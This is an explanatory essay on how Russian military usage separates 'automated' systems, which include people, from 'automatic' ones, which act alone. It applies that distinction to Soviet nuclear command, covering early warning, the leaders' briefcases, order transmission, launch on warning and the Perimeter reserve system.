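# "Automated" and "automatic" in Russian military usage, and how Western accounts misread Russian nuclear automation

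## The two Russian words and the steps of a nuclear launch

Russian technical and military language distinguishes between automated and automatic systems, which English tends to treat as the same. In an automated system (avtomatizirovannaya sistema), people and machines do the work together, while an automatic system (avtomaticheskaya sistema) acts without people. The Soviet Union and later Russia used "automated" for the computer and communication networks that direct their nuclear forces. The general name for such a network is "automated control system", or ASU from its Russian initials. "Control" here translates upravlenie, the directing of forces or equipment.

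Western accounts of Russian nuclear command have often missed the difference between "automated" and "automatic". Some describe human-operated systems as if they ran by themselves. Others make the opposite mistake and take the word "automated" as proof that a person decides whether to fire. The confusion begins with these words, although much of the argument concerns Perimeter, the Soviet reserve system for sending launch orders if an attack destroys normal command.

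### Automated and automatic

Avtomatizirovannyi is a participle of the verb "to automate" and means "that has been automated". Avtomaticheskii is an ordinary adjective meaning "self-acting". (The endings change with the noun, so avtomatizirovannyi and avtomatizirovannaya are the same word.) The participle suggests that people used to do a job and were then given machines to do it with, but not how much of the job the machines took over. Russian grammar allows it to describe a job done entirely by machines, like an automated car wash with no attendant. The distinction between the two words in Russian comes from a technical convention, which engineers wrote into standards and dictionaries.

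Everyday English has no such convention. Automatic doors open without a doorman, and an automated phone line answers without an operator. Few speakers could explain why the adjectives differ. If anything, "automated" sounds more advanced, since people usually call a place with nobody in it "fully automated". In Multitran, an online dictionary that many Russian translators use, one contributor reversed the distinction in a note under the Russian for "automated system", using "automatic" for systems with people present and "automated" for systems without them. The note is one user's opinion and has no authority, but a translator who trusted it would reverse the Russian meaning.

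*GOST 34.003-90* (Zaidenberg, Irz, Kostyukov and colleagues, 1990) set out the convention for engineers across the Soviet Union. A GOST is a state standard, and this one is a glossary of terms for automated systems, prepared under the ministry responsible for electrical equipment and instruments. The state standards committee approved it on 27 December 1990, and it took effect on 1 January 1992, a few days after the Soviet Union dissolved. It replaced two standards, from 1977 and 1984.

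The standard's first entry, 1.1, defines an automated system as one consisting of personnel and a set of means for automating their work, which together carry out assigned functions by processing information. Entry 2.12 defines that set of means as everything in the system except the people. The people are therefore part of the system, and without them only its equipment remains, which is not an automated system in the standard's sense. Slightly earlier official guidance, Gosstandart SSSR's *RD 50-680-88* (1989), reflects the same idea in its scope, which covers "automated organisational-technical systems".

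An "automated workplace" (2.22) in the glossary is a set of hardware and software for a particular kind of work, such as an engineer's or an accountant's, and a person still does that work. For systems of "automated design", the English column gives "CAD" (computer-aided design), which is probably the best clue for an English reader to what the Russian participle means. "Computer-aided command" would mislead fewer people than "automated command" does. The English column has mistakes, such as "heave-duty software", but it does distinguish "automated" from "automatic".

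Appendix 1 defines an automated process as one that a human being and means of automation carry out jointly, and an automatic process as one that runs without human participation. This is the document's clearest statement of the difference, but it has lower standing than entry 1.1, since the appendix is headed "reference" (spravochnoe) and explains general technical terms that a reader needs to follow the rest. Even the main entries were obligatory only in documents and literature that fell under the state's standardisation work, and were merely recommended for scientific, reference and teaching texts. A retired officer talking to a newspaper did not have to follow them, so his choice of word is weaker evidence than the same word in a design specification.

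*GOST 34.003-90* is also mostly a civilian document. Its section on military automated control systems has a single entry, which defines their "stability" as survivability, resistance to interference and reliability taken together. The standard doesn't cover weapons or who may order their use. The military's own definitions, which date back at least to a 1965 dictionary, cover those subjects.

### Automatic parts inside automated wholes

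Soviet engineers treated automatic and automated systems as separate kinds, but the two overlap. The USSR State Committee for Standards (1984) listed "automatic and automated systems" next to each other when describing the scope of a standard for industrial instruments. Entry 1.4 of the 1990 glossary, however, defines a "task" of an automated system as a function, or part of a function, that forms a formalised set of automatic actions leading to a result of a given kind. One would therefore expect an automated system to include automatic actions, performed by its equipment.

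The extent of human involvement can vary between functions of the same system. At one end, a human performs the function alone (4.12, "manual mode" in the English column). In the "dialogue" mode of entry 4.11, a person steers the solution of a task, changing its conditions or the order of operations after weighing the information that the equipment presents. The glossary also has an entry for a "local automatic system" (7.2) in industrial plants, a group of devices that controls or monitors part of the plant by itself. In a power station, for example, operators run the station as a whole, while a regulator in the boiler house holds the pressure steady without their involvement. The station's control system is therefore automated, even though its pressure regulation is automatic.

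So "automated" describes the system as a whole, without specifying whether a particular operation involves a person. Finding that out requires examining the operation itself.

Thirty years later, Russian control scientists still observe the distinction. *Teoriya upravleniya* ("Control Theory"; Agaev, Aleskerov et al., 2024), a dictionary of 1,047 terms from the control-science institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, defines automated control as control with a human in the loop. It defines automatic control as control with no human in the loop, where both the controlling and the controlled system are technical or "cybernetic" objects. New standards also use the participle. *GOST R 71765-2024* (2024), in force since 30 November 2024, has "automated control systems" in its title.

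The newer definition gives more detail than the old one about what the human does, but it is also looser. According to Agaev and colleagues, the person in an automated system retains "some functions". These may be the most general ones, such as setting goals or checking results, or simply those that do not lend themselves to automation. (The Russian for checking is kontrol', which looks like "control" but means monitoring or verification.) A commander who chooses the target and a technician who replaces a failed circuit board could both meet this definition, at least on a generous reading of "in the loop". It does not require that the person keep the most important decision.

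A third word, "autonomous" (avtonomnyi), also needs care. The same dictionary defines an autonomous system as one able to perform tasks or make decisions without human intervention, which is close to the current English sense. But it also defines autonomous navigation as navigation without information from outside sources such as radio beacons. A ship with a full crew can navigate autonomously in that sense. Russian military writers often use the word in this older way, to describe something self-sufficient or decentralised but not necessarily unmanned.

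### The five steps of a launch

If we cannot tell from the word for the whole system what happens inside it, we need to examine each step of a nuclear launch separately, and dividing the launch into five steps is enough.

1. **Detecting** an attack: satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, radars pick up objects in flight, or other sensors register explosions.
2. **Assessing** it: working out whether the signals are real, how large the attack is and where it comes from.
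3. **Deciding** whether to strike back, and with what.
4. **Transmitting** the order to the forces that hold the weapons.
5. **Launching** the missiles once the order has arrived.

This division follows the way Soviet engineers broke control down. Appendix 1 of *GOST 34.003-90* describes control as assessing the situation and the state of the controlled object, choosing what to do to it, and doing it. Entry 7.3, on industrial processes, adds gathering information as a first step, which makes four operations. The fifth comes from splitting the last operation into sending the order and firing the missile. These are separate problems because a launch order may have to cross a continent under attack before anyone or anything can act on it, whereas in a factory the signal and the valve may be metres apart. Different people or machines may handle the two steps.

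In a real event, the steps would overlap. Assessment continues while new detections come in, and a commander may authorise some preparations before deciding whether to strike. One can still ask of each step whether a person takes part while it is happening, and the answer for one step does not determine the answer for the next.

### One system in two versions

A hypothetical country has missiles in silos, a few warning satellites, a ring of radars and an underground command post with a staff of thirty. Its engineers have designed two versions of its control system, with nearly identical equipment.

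In the first version, satellites detect a group of rocket launches. A computer compares the satellite data with the radar tracks, discards what looks like noise, and shows the duty officers an estimate of forty missiles, the first due in twenty minutes. The officers check the sensors for faults and ask a second radar station for its readings. They tell the president, who orders a strike and enters a code. The remaining steps involve no human action. Machines encipher the order, find a working line to each silo, repeat the message if it isn't acknowledged, and start the countdowns.

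In the second version, the engineers have added a rule to the program. If satellites and radars both show more than ten incoming missiles for ninety seconds, the computer sends the launch order itself. The staff of thirty still repair equipment, watch the displays and log faults, but the program does not wait for them, and they cannot stop it in time.

| Step | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
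| Detecting | Automatic | Automatic |
| Assessing | Computer estimates, officers judge | Automatic |
| Deciding | The president | Automatic, by a rule set beforehand |
| Transmitting | Automatic | Automatic |
| Launching | Automatic | Automatic |

Three of the five steps are automatic in both versions, but the decision is automatic only in the second. Seeing missiles fire from their silos with no crew at the controls would therefore not show which version the country had built. Visiting the command post would not help much either, since it has people in it in both versions. To tell the versions apart, an observer would need to know what the program does when its conditions are met, and whether it must then wait for a person.

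One could object that people decided in the second version too, since somebody wrote the rule and somebody approved it. That is true, and it is why "delegation" is a useful word here, for handing a step in the launch process to a machine, or to lower-ranking people, before the event. But the people who approved the rule did so without knowing anything about the particular attack, or false alarm, that would one day trigger it. If a flock of faulty signals satisfies the conditions, the first version offers a moment at which someone may doubt them and the second does not. (Whether the president would use that moment well, with twenty minutes left, is a separate matter.)

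A Russian engineer would clearly call the first an automated system. The second is harder to classify. Its process from detection to launch is automatic under Appendix 1, because no human takes part in it. But the organisation, with its thirty staff and the equipment that supports their work, could still count as an automated system under entry 1.1, and an official catalogue might well list it as one.

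Each of the two common misreadings matches one of these cases. A translator who renders the first country's "automated" system as "automatic" wrongly tells English readers that the president has no part in it. An analyst who knows the Russian convention and finds the word "automated" in the second country's documents may report that a person makes the decision, but the people in that system have other tasks.

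## Soviet military definitions and their English translations, 1965 to 2001

Soviet officers were writing about automated command nearly thirty years before *GOST 34.003-90* defined "automated system" for engineers. At first they wanted computers mainly because their headquarters could not keep up with the paperwork.

### Why Soviet staffs wanted computers

In 1965 two Soviet colonels, Tkačenko and Fedotov, described staffs that still worked with telephones, typewriters, rulers, erasers and coloured pencils, equipment that had hardly changed since the end of the Second World War. The Czech translation of their paper is titled *Základní požadavky na automatizované systémy velení vojskům a možné zásady jejich výstavby* ("Basic requirements for automated troop command systems and possible principles for building them"). Reports were usually out of date by the time a commander had to act on them.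 The colonels expected the next war to move much faster, with tanks attacking deep into enemy territory straight after nuclear strikes.

Their main example was tracking radioactive contamination. To do this across the zone of one front (a grouping of several armies), a staff would have to collect more than three million numbers in ten days. The colonels estimated that interpreting each number and marking it on a map would take ten seconds, and that the work would occupy at least 25 officers around the clock, though their own figures work out to about 35. Staffs had been growing for fifty years, and the colonels saw no point in trying to shrink them without better equipment.

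Officers made the same case in secret. In *The Use of Mathematical Network Planning Methods in Military Affairs*, which the CIA later translated from a classified Soviet journal, Pospelov, Zubkov and Barishpolets (1967) called the struggle to gain time one of the most important problems of a nuclear war. To find the delays, they diagrammed every task from detecting an enemy nuclear weapon to destroying it. People carried out these tasks, from the front commander and his staff down to the missile crews. Zubkov had contributed to a 1962 article on automating troop control, so the idea is older than the texts published in 1965.

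*A vezetés automatizálásának alapelvei és első eredményei a szovjet fegyveres erőknél II* (Négyesi, 2016), a Hungarian history of Soviet military computing, dates the Soviet computer age from 4 December 1948, when the authorities issued a certificate for an automatic digital computer. One such computer, the M-1, went into service on 15 December 1951. Its Russian description used avtomaticheskaya, which is reasonable, since a computer runs its program by itself. A command system that included such computers was called avtomatizirovannaya because officers were also part of it. Some early military computers did work that no staff could have done by hand. The M-40, developed in 1956, performed 40,000 operations a second for radars that tracked ballistic missiles.

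Tkačenko and Fedotov distinguished the two words much as the civil standard later did. Their example of an automatic system was the control of weapons, and their example of an automated one was the command system of a division or an army. In the command of troops, the colonels wanted the commander to keep the leading and deciding role while machines collected reports, did calculations and copied out orders. For missiles and other very fast weapons, they wanted the whole process fully automated, from detecting a target to launching the weapon and checking the result.

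Taken literally, that covers all five steps of a launch, including the decision. It probably does not refer to intercontinental missiles, since the article is about field forces and the same sentence mentions aircraft taking off, which suggests air defence. But it shows that Soviet officers in 1965 had no objection in principle to taking people out of a firing sequence when they would be too slow.

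Later Soviet principles put more emphasis on the human role. According to *A vezetés automatizálásának alapelvei és első eredményei a szovjet fegyveres erőknél I* (Négyesi 2017), which relies partly on a 1977 Soviet book, the first principle of an automated troop control system was that people played the main part. Machines could gather, transmit and display information, but people assessed the situation and made the decisions. These systems were also supposed to include subordinate units' weapons and the automatic systems that controlled those weapons. Because the principles describe what designers ought to do, they are good evidence of how Soviet theorists thought about command but weaker evidence of how any particular system worked.

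### The definitions of 1965

The USSR Ministry of Defense's *Dictionary of Basic Military Terms* (1965) gave officers official definitions. The ministry's publishing house printed 27,000 copies. The faculty of the General Staff Academy, the highest Soviet military school, compiled the 1,600 entries and complained in the foreword of a "marked lack of coordination in terminology" in Soviet military writing, so Soviet authors may not all have used these words strictly. Canadian government translators produced the English version, which the US Air Force sponsored as part of a series of Soviet military works.

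Entry 39 defines an automated troop control system as one in which computers and other equipment help to collect, process, store and output information and to perform calculations. The system improves the work of "commands and staffs". The entry neither lists decision-making among the equipment's functions nor reserves it for people, although a person surely made the decisions in the command of troops in 1965. A system that performed all the listed functions and also sent out a launch order by itself would still fit the definition.

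The next entry, on automated control of air defence troops, describes the system as a "complex of technical equipment", which excludes the people who use it. *GOST 34.003-90* later counted personnel as part of any automated system. An analyst who applies the 1990 definition to a document from the 1960s may therefore wrongly conclude that the system it describes includes personnel.

Most of the entries for automatic things describe devices with one job. An automatic jamming station (entry 42) tunes its transmitter to the wavelength of the enemy's radio and jams it without intervention by the station's operator. An autopilot (entry 52) holds an aircraft's course and altitude without the pilot's direct participation. Entry 46 covers the automatic measurement of nuclear explosions, in which instruments work out the position, altitude and yield of a burst from signs such as the length of the heat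 pulse and the size of the cloud. In a nuclear launch, this measurement would be part of the detecting step.

In practice, the USSR Ministry of Defense dictionary tends to use "automatic" for a device and "automated" for a large system. This fits the pattern of automatic parts inside automated wholes, but it also means that the choice of word partly reflects the size of what it describes.

In communications the difference between the two words is very small. Entry 41 describes automated channels, such as a line of radio relays divided into sections of 200 to 500 kilometres. Staff at the main stations monitor and control the uncrewed relays between them. Entry 43 describes automatic military telegraphy, in which a message prepared in advance on punched tape passes through every station on the way without a telegraphist taking part. Both systems have people at the ends but none in between.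 Perhaps the compilers called the first one automated because staff can switch equipment on and off while the channel is working, but they do not give a reason. If either system carried a launch order, transmission would be largely automatic.

One other entry directly concerns decisions. An "operational algorithm" (entry 62) is a sequence of logical reasoning and calculation for analysing a situation and reaching a decision. According to the entry, it serves as the basis for a mathematical algorithm, which entry 61 defines as a set of operations that follow strict rules and lead unfailingly to a solution. The General Staff's teachers evidently thought that at least part of a commander's reasoning could become a set of rules. Tkačenko and Fedotov were more cautious. They thought that orders and directives mostly could not be put into a standard form, and that nobody had fully formalised how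 intelligence officers judge whether a report is true.

### What "under human control" might mean

Entry 37 makes the contrast between the two words less clear. It defines an automated radio system (the Russian adjective, radiotekhnicheskaya, also covers radar) as equipment whose basic processes run "automatically, without human intervention, but under human control". The system seems to count as automated rather than automatic because a person controls it.

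The English edition does not print the Russian noun it translates as "control", which could be either upravlenie or kontrol'. This person directs the equipment if the noun is upravlenie, but if it is kontrol', he watches the equipment, checks that it is working properly, and perhaps steps in when it isn't.

Kontrol' is more likely, to judge by a similar phrase in another dictionary of the period. Bogatskiy, Kuznetsov and Shapovalov (1968), in *Dictionary of Missile and Artillery Terms*, define an avtomat, or automatic machine, as a device that carries out a process without a human's direct participation but "monitored by" one. They describe an automatic gun in nearly the same way. Each further shot comes without direct human participation "but under human supervision". (Their book has less authority than the General Staff's. It was for a broad readership that included writers, poets and artists,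 and the compilers wanted to replace an artillery dictionary from 1840.)

The automatic gun and the automated radio system are both supervised, so supervision cannot be the difference between the two terms. "Under human control" in entry 37 does not imply that a human decides, because an officer could watch such a radar all night without taking part in any of its operations. An automatic gun still has a gunner, who chooses when to open fire and when to stop, while the gun does the loading in between. "Without human participation" must therefore refer to a particular step, or it would not be true of the gun.

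### False friends

Upravlenie is the hardest of these words to translate because its meaning ranges from a general directing an army to instruments steering a missile in flight. The English edition of the USSR Ministry of Defense dictionary translates it as "command and control" in entry 39, "fire control" in entry 36 and "guiding" in entry 69, while the American editor suggests "control of troops" or "military management" in a note on terms. The CIA's translators of Pospelov and colleagues used "control" nearly everywhere and wrote of "control posts", which most English-speaking officers would call command posts. The Czech version of the colonels' article seems to use three different words for it, meaning commanding, controlling and operating.

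Each of these translations makes sense in context, but an English reader cannot see that they all go back to the same Russian word. The Russian heading of entry 36, for example, refers to the control of "combat means", or weapons in general, but the English translation, "automation of fire control", suggests aiming guns.

Kontrol' is narrower than English "control", so translating it by its sound is a mistake. NATO (2001), a glossary of Russian and NATO military terms in English, Russian and French, lists kontrol' kosmicheskogo prostranstva as one of the tasks of "aerospace defence" and correctly translates it as "space surveillance". The translation "control of outer space" would sound like an attempt to dominate it.

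Boevoe upravlenie is usually translated as "combat control" or "battle management". The phrase appears in avtomatizirovannaya sistema boevogo upravleniya (ASBU), the Russian name for an automated combat control system, which carries orders to strategic forces and reports back on their state. "Battle management" wrongly suggests that a computer runs the battle. The word boevoe, "combat", can also mislead, because it often describes forces that are only ready to fight. The NATO glossary translates boevoe dezhurstvo as "combat alert duty", which crews perform in peacetime as they watch for the start of an attack. According to the Russian definition, these forces act on a signal from a senior commander, or in urgent cases on the decision of the officer commanding the unit on duty. In those urgent cases the decision passes to a lower-ranking officer, not to a machine, although the entry concerns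 alert forces in general and does not mention nuclear weapons.

Avtonomnyi is probably the easiest term to misread, since "autonomous weapon" now means one that picks its own targets. In entry 49 of the USSR Ministry of Defense dictionary, autonomous control of air defence means independent, decentralised control from a command post. The people at that post run their part of the battle without waiting for a higher headquarters. Entry 50 uses the related noun avtonomnost' for a submarine's endurance, the number of days it can stay at sea without taking on fuel or stores.

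When applied to missiles, "autonomous" comes closer to its modern meaning. Bogatskiy and colleagues describe autonomous control of a missile, which their American translators sensibly called "self-contained". Instruments on board measure how far the missile has strayed from its planned path and correct its course without signals from the ground. Nobody intervenes during the flight, but the missile makes no choices, because people worked out the whole path before launch.

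| Russian term | Literal sense | Common English rendering | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| avtomatizirovannaya sistema | system that has been automated | automated system, sometimes automatic system | Thinking that it runs without people, or that a person must be taking the decisions |
| avtomaticheskaya sistema | self-acting system | automatic system, sometimes automated system | Thinking that operators share the work, if the translator chose "automated" |
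| upravlenie | directing, running | control, command and control, management | Missing that the word can include the commander's decision |
| kontrol' | checking | control | Thinking that a person directs a machine when he only monitors it |
| boevoe upravlenie | directing forces for combat | combat control, battle management | Imagining a computer that conducts the battle |
| avtonomnoe upravlenie | self-sufficient control | autonomous control | Assuming that no person is in charge |

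### Two opposite slips

In entry 38, the Canadian translators mistranslated the Russian heading avtomatizirovannaya sistema navigatsii as "automatic navigational system". The system works out the position of an aircraft or ship automatically, but the steering can be either automatic or manual. The translators did not generally treat "automated" and "automatic" as the same, since they used "automated" for the same participle in the entries on either side. The word "automatically" in the definition may have misled them.

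The American editor had hoped that the dictionary would "help prevent misunderstandings" of Soviet military affairs. This error does little harm, because the definition directly under the heading mentions manual steering. It would be more serious in a newspaper or in a list of terms without definitions. Some later press reports on Russian nuclear command confused the words in the same way.

The NATO glossary has the reverse mistake. Its Russian entry for reconnaissance craft includes avtomaticheskie ("automatic") drifting balloons, which the English version calls "automated" and the French version automatisés. The Canadian translators had correctly called the same kind of balloon an "automatic aerostat" decades earlier, in entry 44. These errors about a balloon and a ship's compass are minor, but experienced military translators made them in both directions, in books meant to explain terms,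 so careless journalists cannot be to blame for all the later confusion.

The glossary's English entry for an automated command and control system keeps the word "automated", but the glossary has no entry for "automatic" that would show readers the contrast. NATO's French version drops the word and calls the system an "information and command system", which is arguably clearer.

The English definition also differs slightly from the Russian. In Russian, the system uses equipment intended for "realising" the functions of the command bodies, whereas in English the equipment is designed to "support" them. Realizatsiya is a vague word that could mean only helping a staff to do its job or doing the job itself.

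This difference matters more because the English version also changes the definition of upravlenie voyskami ("command and control"). The Russian text lists prinyatie resheniya, taking the decision on an operation or battle, as one part of command. The English version replaces this with "issuing the commander's plan". As a result, the Russian text describes equipment that realises the functions of bodies whose work includes deciding, while the English describes equipment that supports a headquarters that issues plans.

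The Russian wording leaves more room for a machine to take over part of a commander's work than an English reader would guess, but it does not prove that Russian machines make decisions. The list of an automated system's functions includes collecting information, displaying the situation, calculating, modelling and preparing data for decisions, but not making the decisions.

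## What Soviet strategic command left to machines, 1967 to 1985

In the 1960s a Soviet launch order would have reached the missile units over the armed forces' general communication lines. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the first serious Soviet study of nuclear strategy came in the second half of that decade. Rival missile designers were arguing about what to build next, and a government commission settled the dispute by recommending that the country plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. That plan required silos that could survive a nuclear attack and a command network that could still deliver orders after one. Soviet engineers spent about the next fifteen years building the network.

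Very few official documents about Soviet strategic command have become public. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, and nearly everyone else who writes on the subject rely mostly on memoirs and interviews. The ordinary chain of command is still fairly clear, but Perimeter, the reserve system, is much less so.

### Early warning

The Soviet Union decided in 1967 to build a prototype early-warning complex. By August 1970 it had two radars working, near Murmansk and Riga, and a command post near Moscow. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin 2019) gives these dates and includes among the design principles automating the production of warning messages as far as possible. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian arms control researcher who once served in the Soviet air force, explains that the chief designers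 trusted the program more than the operator. Highly qualified specialists had written the algorithm and kept testing and improving it, while the operator had less training and might be in an emotional state.

The computer gives each alarm a threat level, such as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch", and raises or lowers that level automatically. The warning goes out without the operator's approval. He then reports over a separate channel that it has gone out, and can argue that his superiors should block it as an error.

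Above the operator were command posts at his own division, the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, in ascending order. Officers at each post could evaluate an alarm before passing it on. If an alarm indicated a large enough attack, though, the system may have sent it straight to the top and left the lower posts to evaluate it afterwards, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited. This would have saved time, but alarms of the largest attacks would have reached the top with the least human checking.

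An incident on 13 January 1978 shows how little it took to start a false alarm. While showing a senior Party official how the system worked, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

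The best-known false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, less than a year after the military formally accepted its warning satellites for service. A computer at the satellite command centre in the Kaluga region reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The alarm went automatically to the early-warning army and apparently on to the General Staff. The crew found no fault in the equipment or software. But the operators could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. A commission later found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

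Petrov also doubted the alarm because he thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Americans would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and that such a new system might well be wrong. None of this was in the data the computer processed. Podvig thinks the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate, because other command centres would probably have recognised the error too. Even if they had not, the next step would have been a preparatory order, which does not launch missiles.

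In Russian terms, the detection that night was automatic, but the system was automated because a person made the assessment. According to Ryabikhin, the designers of the satellite system planned a visual channel for the operator alongside the automatic one but later eliminated it. If that channel supplied the picture Petrov consulted, his successors had less information than he did, though the system was still "automated" by any Russian definition.

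### Kazbek, Cheget and the preliminary command

Once the General Staff's command centre has accepted an alarm, its duty officer contacts the country's leaders through a system called Kazbek. Ryabikhin calls Kazbek in English the "Combat Management Automated (computer aided) System" of the strategic forces, evidently translating the Russian for automated combat control system (ASBU). "Computer aided" describes it well, since the equipment connects people, shows them information and carries their codes.

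Its portable terminal, the Cheget, is the Russian "nuclear briefcase". The head of state, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff have one each. According to Ryabikhin, permission to use nuclear weapons takes effect when the command posts receive a code from at least two of the three. Podvig is more careful, and writes that no reliable information exists about exactly who must join the leaders' conference call. He considers it almost certain, however, that a Soviet General Secretary could not order a launch alone. (He also calls the leaders' communication network Kavkaz, whereas the 2001 chapter uses Kazbek for it.)

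Another set of terminals, called Krokus, shows senior officers the likely size of the attack and the area where the warheads would land. The leaders would therefore be judging a computer-generated estimate, probably in a few minutes and with no means of checking it. Humans make the decision, but it depends heavily on the automatic steps before it.

In peacetime the network is physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders must first send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which connects the links of the system so that a launch order can pass. Since this command fires nothing, he thinks leaders might issue it fairly readily. The General Staff would then wait for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and only after that could the leaders give the launch order. They could also choose not to respond. Podvig suggests they might have treated a single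 missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

Some of the automation was meant to prevent a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a lock that stopped the supreme commander from issuing a launch order until the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he would have needed staff at the central command post to generate the signal by hand, on orders from both him and the minister of defence. Podvig also learned from an interview with a former Soviet official that the designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

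### Signal and the orders to missile units

The General Staff sent the launch order to the missile units through the automated combat control system of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operates Russia's land-based missiles. The Soviet versions of this system were called Signal, and later models included Signal-M and Signal-A. The order contained a unique code to prove it was genuine, a code for the chosen plan, and the codes that released the weapons. It also went out over many backup channels, and relay stations passed it to submarines and bombers.

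Signal transmitted orders quickly. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with former Soviet officials, includes one with General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Korobushin said that a decision took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to all the launch sites in the Soviet Union. A chain of officers could not read, verify and repeat an order that quickly, so machines must have relayed it with almost no human involvement.

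People still received the orders that the equipment transmitted, and they did not always obey them. In the mid-1970s a malfunction generated an order to put the Strategic Rocket Forces on combat alert. It went out automatically to about thirty command centres, from the central post down to the divisions. Only one of them, a division, obeyed, and all the others recognised the order as a mistake. This was an order to raise readiness, not to launch, and officers might have treated a launch order with valid codes very differently.

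What people did in the last step is less clear. The 2001 chapter treats the launch of silo missiles without the crew of the regimental command post as a special feature of Perimeter, which implies that crews normally took part. Ryabikhin likewise lists sending orders directly to launchers as a feature of a newer command system, due some time after 2016. But Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, a short article that includes a long exchange with a reader, says that missiles could leave their silos without any action by regimental or divisional crews. He insists that this has very little to do with an automatic decision to retaliate, and he is surely right, because launching missiles is a separate step from deciding to launch them.

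### Launch on warning

Translators usually render the Russian term otvetno-vstrechnyi udar as "launch on warning". Udar means "strike", otvetnyi means "in reply", and vstrechnyi describes something coming the other way, such as oncoming traffic. The literal translation in Hines's thesis is "retaliatory-meeting strike", a strike in reply that meets the enemy's missiles on their way in.

In both languages, the term describes when one side launches, which is after it has detected an attack and before the attacking warheads arrive. Somebody may or may not make a decision in between. The English phrase can sound as if the warning itself sets off the launch, while the Russian phrase contains no word for a warning or a trigger.

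Korobushin's figures leave time for that decision. Satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviet command did not regard it as confirmed until radars had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. He thought this was more than enough time even if the leadership took over ten minutes to decide. If they took exactly ten, the order needed another 13 seconds and the missiles in their silos took 60 seconds to get ready, a little under three minutes would remain. The machines were fast so that the leadership could have most of the available time to decide, which a system that launched by itself would not need to allow for.

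Sources disagree on whether the Soviet Union planned to launch before any warhead had landed. Dvorkin (2015) lists launch on warning as one of three types of nuclear strike that emerged from the Cold War, alongside a first strike and a retaliatory strike, and connects it with early-warning data. Podvig argues that it was not the main Soviet plan. The country had no radars far beyond its borders, and its own radars detected incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision. In his view, the Soviet Union moved in the early 1980s to a slightly different plan, "launch from under attack", in which the leaders would wait for the first nuclear explosions and then launch while other warheads were still in the air.

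Some of this disagreement may be about words. Gennady Khromov, who worked for decades with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, used otvetno-vstrechnyi udar for a launch after the first explosions and vstrechnyi udar for a launch on warning alone. Korobushin seems to have used otvetno-vstrechnyi udar for a launch on warning alone. If Soviet insiders differed like this, a translator who always renders that term as "launch on warning" will sometimes place the decision several minutes too early.

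The launch is not automatic in either version. Podvig thinks that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch based only on early-warning data, but that leaders would have found it extremely risky. Russia's published nuclear policy of 2020 lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the circumstances in which Russia "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons, which leaves a leader free not to use them.

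### Perimeter

All of this depends on leaders who are alive and can reach their forces. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet officials had good reason to worry that their orders would not get through. A. S. Kalashnikov, who had tested missiles for the Soviet military, told Hines that communications were then the country's Achilles' heel. The American cable network had many nodes and was difficult to knock out, while the Soviet cables did badly in models of a nuclear attack. A few well-placed warheads might have kept a launch order from reaching hundreds of working missiles.

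Perimeter was meant to get the order through if the main channels failed. Podvig uses the name for a reserve communication channel, consisting of command missiles and the equipment that fires them. Other writers use it for the whole arrangement, including the protected command post and the rules under which its officers could act. This broader meaning includes a decision as well as the transmission of an order, so writers who agree about the equipment can still disagree about whether Perimeter "decides" anything.

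In the broad sense, the process starts with the leaders. The system is off in peacetime. Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set it off, and Korobushin replied that it "is to be activated only during a crisis". According to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander must authorise the central or a reserve command post in advance to retaliate without him. He would probably do so when he issued the preliminary command, before he knew whether an attack was coming.

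This is delegation in the plainest sense. The 2001 chapter gives two conditions that must hold besides his authorisation.

First, a network of sensors has to register nuclear explosions on the country's territory. The chapter mentions seismic signals and "other effects" of explosions, and Korobushin named light, radioactivity and a jump in air pressure. The technology already existed, since the USSR Ministry of Defense had included automatic measurement of nuclear explosions in its 1965 dictionary. Using several kinds of signal makes sense because it helps distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, which gives off no flash, or from lightning, which doesn't shake the ground.

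The equipment must also confirm that contact with the supreme commander has been lost. If he can still reach his forces, he can give or withhold the order himself, and the reserve post should not act for him. In Podvig's newer account, the reserve post must also have lost contact with the central command post of the General Staff. Neither lost contact nor an explosion is enough alone. During a crisis with the system switched on, however, one accidental explosion that also cut the right cables might satisfy both conditions, and much would then depend on the officers at the reserve command post.

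These officers would be on duty in a heavily protected bunker. The 2001 chapter says that once all the conditions hold, the command centre "can launch strategic vehicles using its own authorizing codes". According to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a 2009 magazine article gives this authority to a single man with a launch button. Podvig refers to "operators" but does not say how many.

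If they went ahead, they would fire the command missiles. Each carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead and broadcast the launch order and release codes for 20 to 50 minutes while it flew over the missile fields. The first ones were adapted from the MR UR-100, an intercontinental missile that NATO called the SS-17, and the shorter-range Pioneer, or SS-20. Vitalii Kataev, a former strategic arms adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines that the command missiles stood near the clusters of ordinary silos but not among them. Each was linked to a particular cluster. Korobushin said the command missiles' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the figure he gave for the rest of the force.

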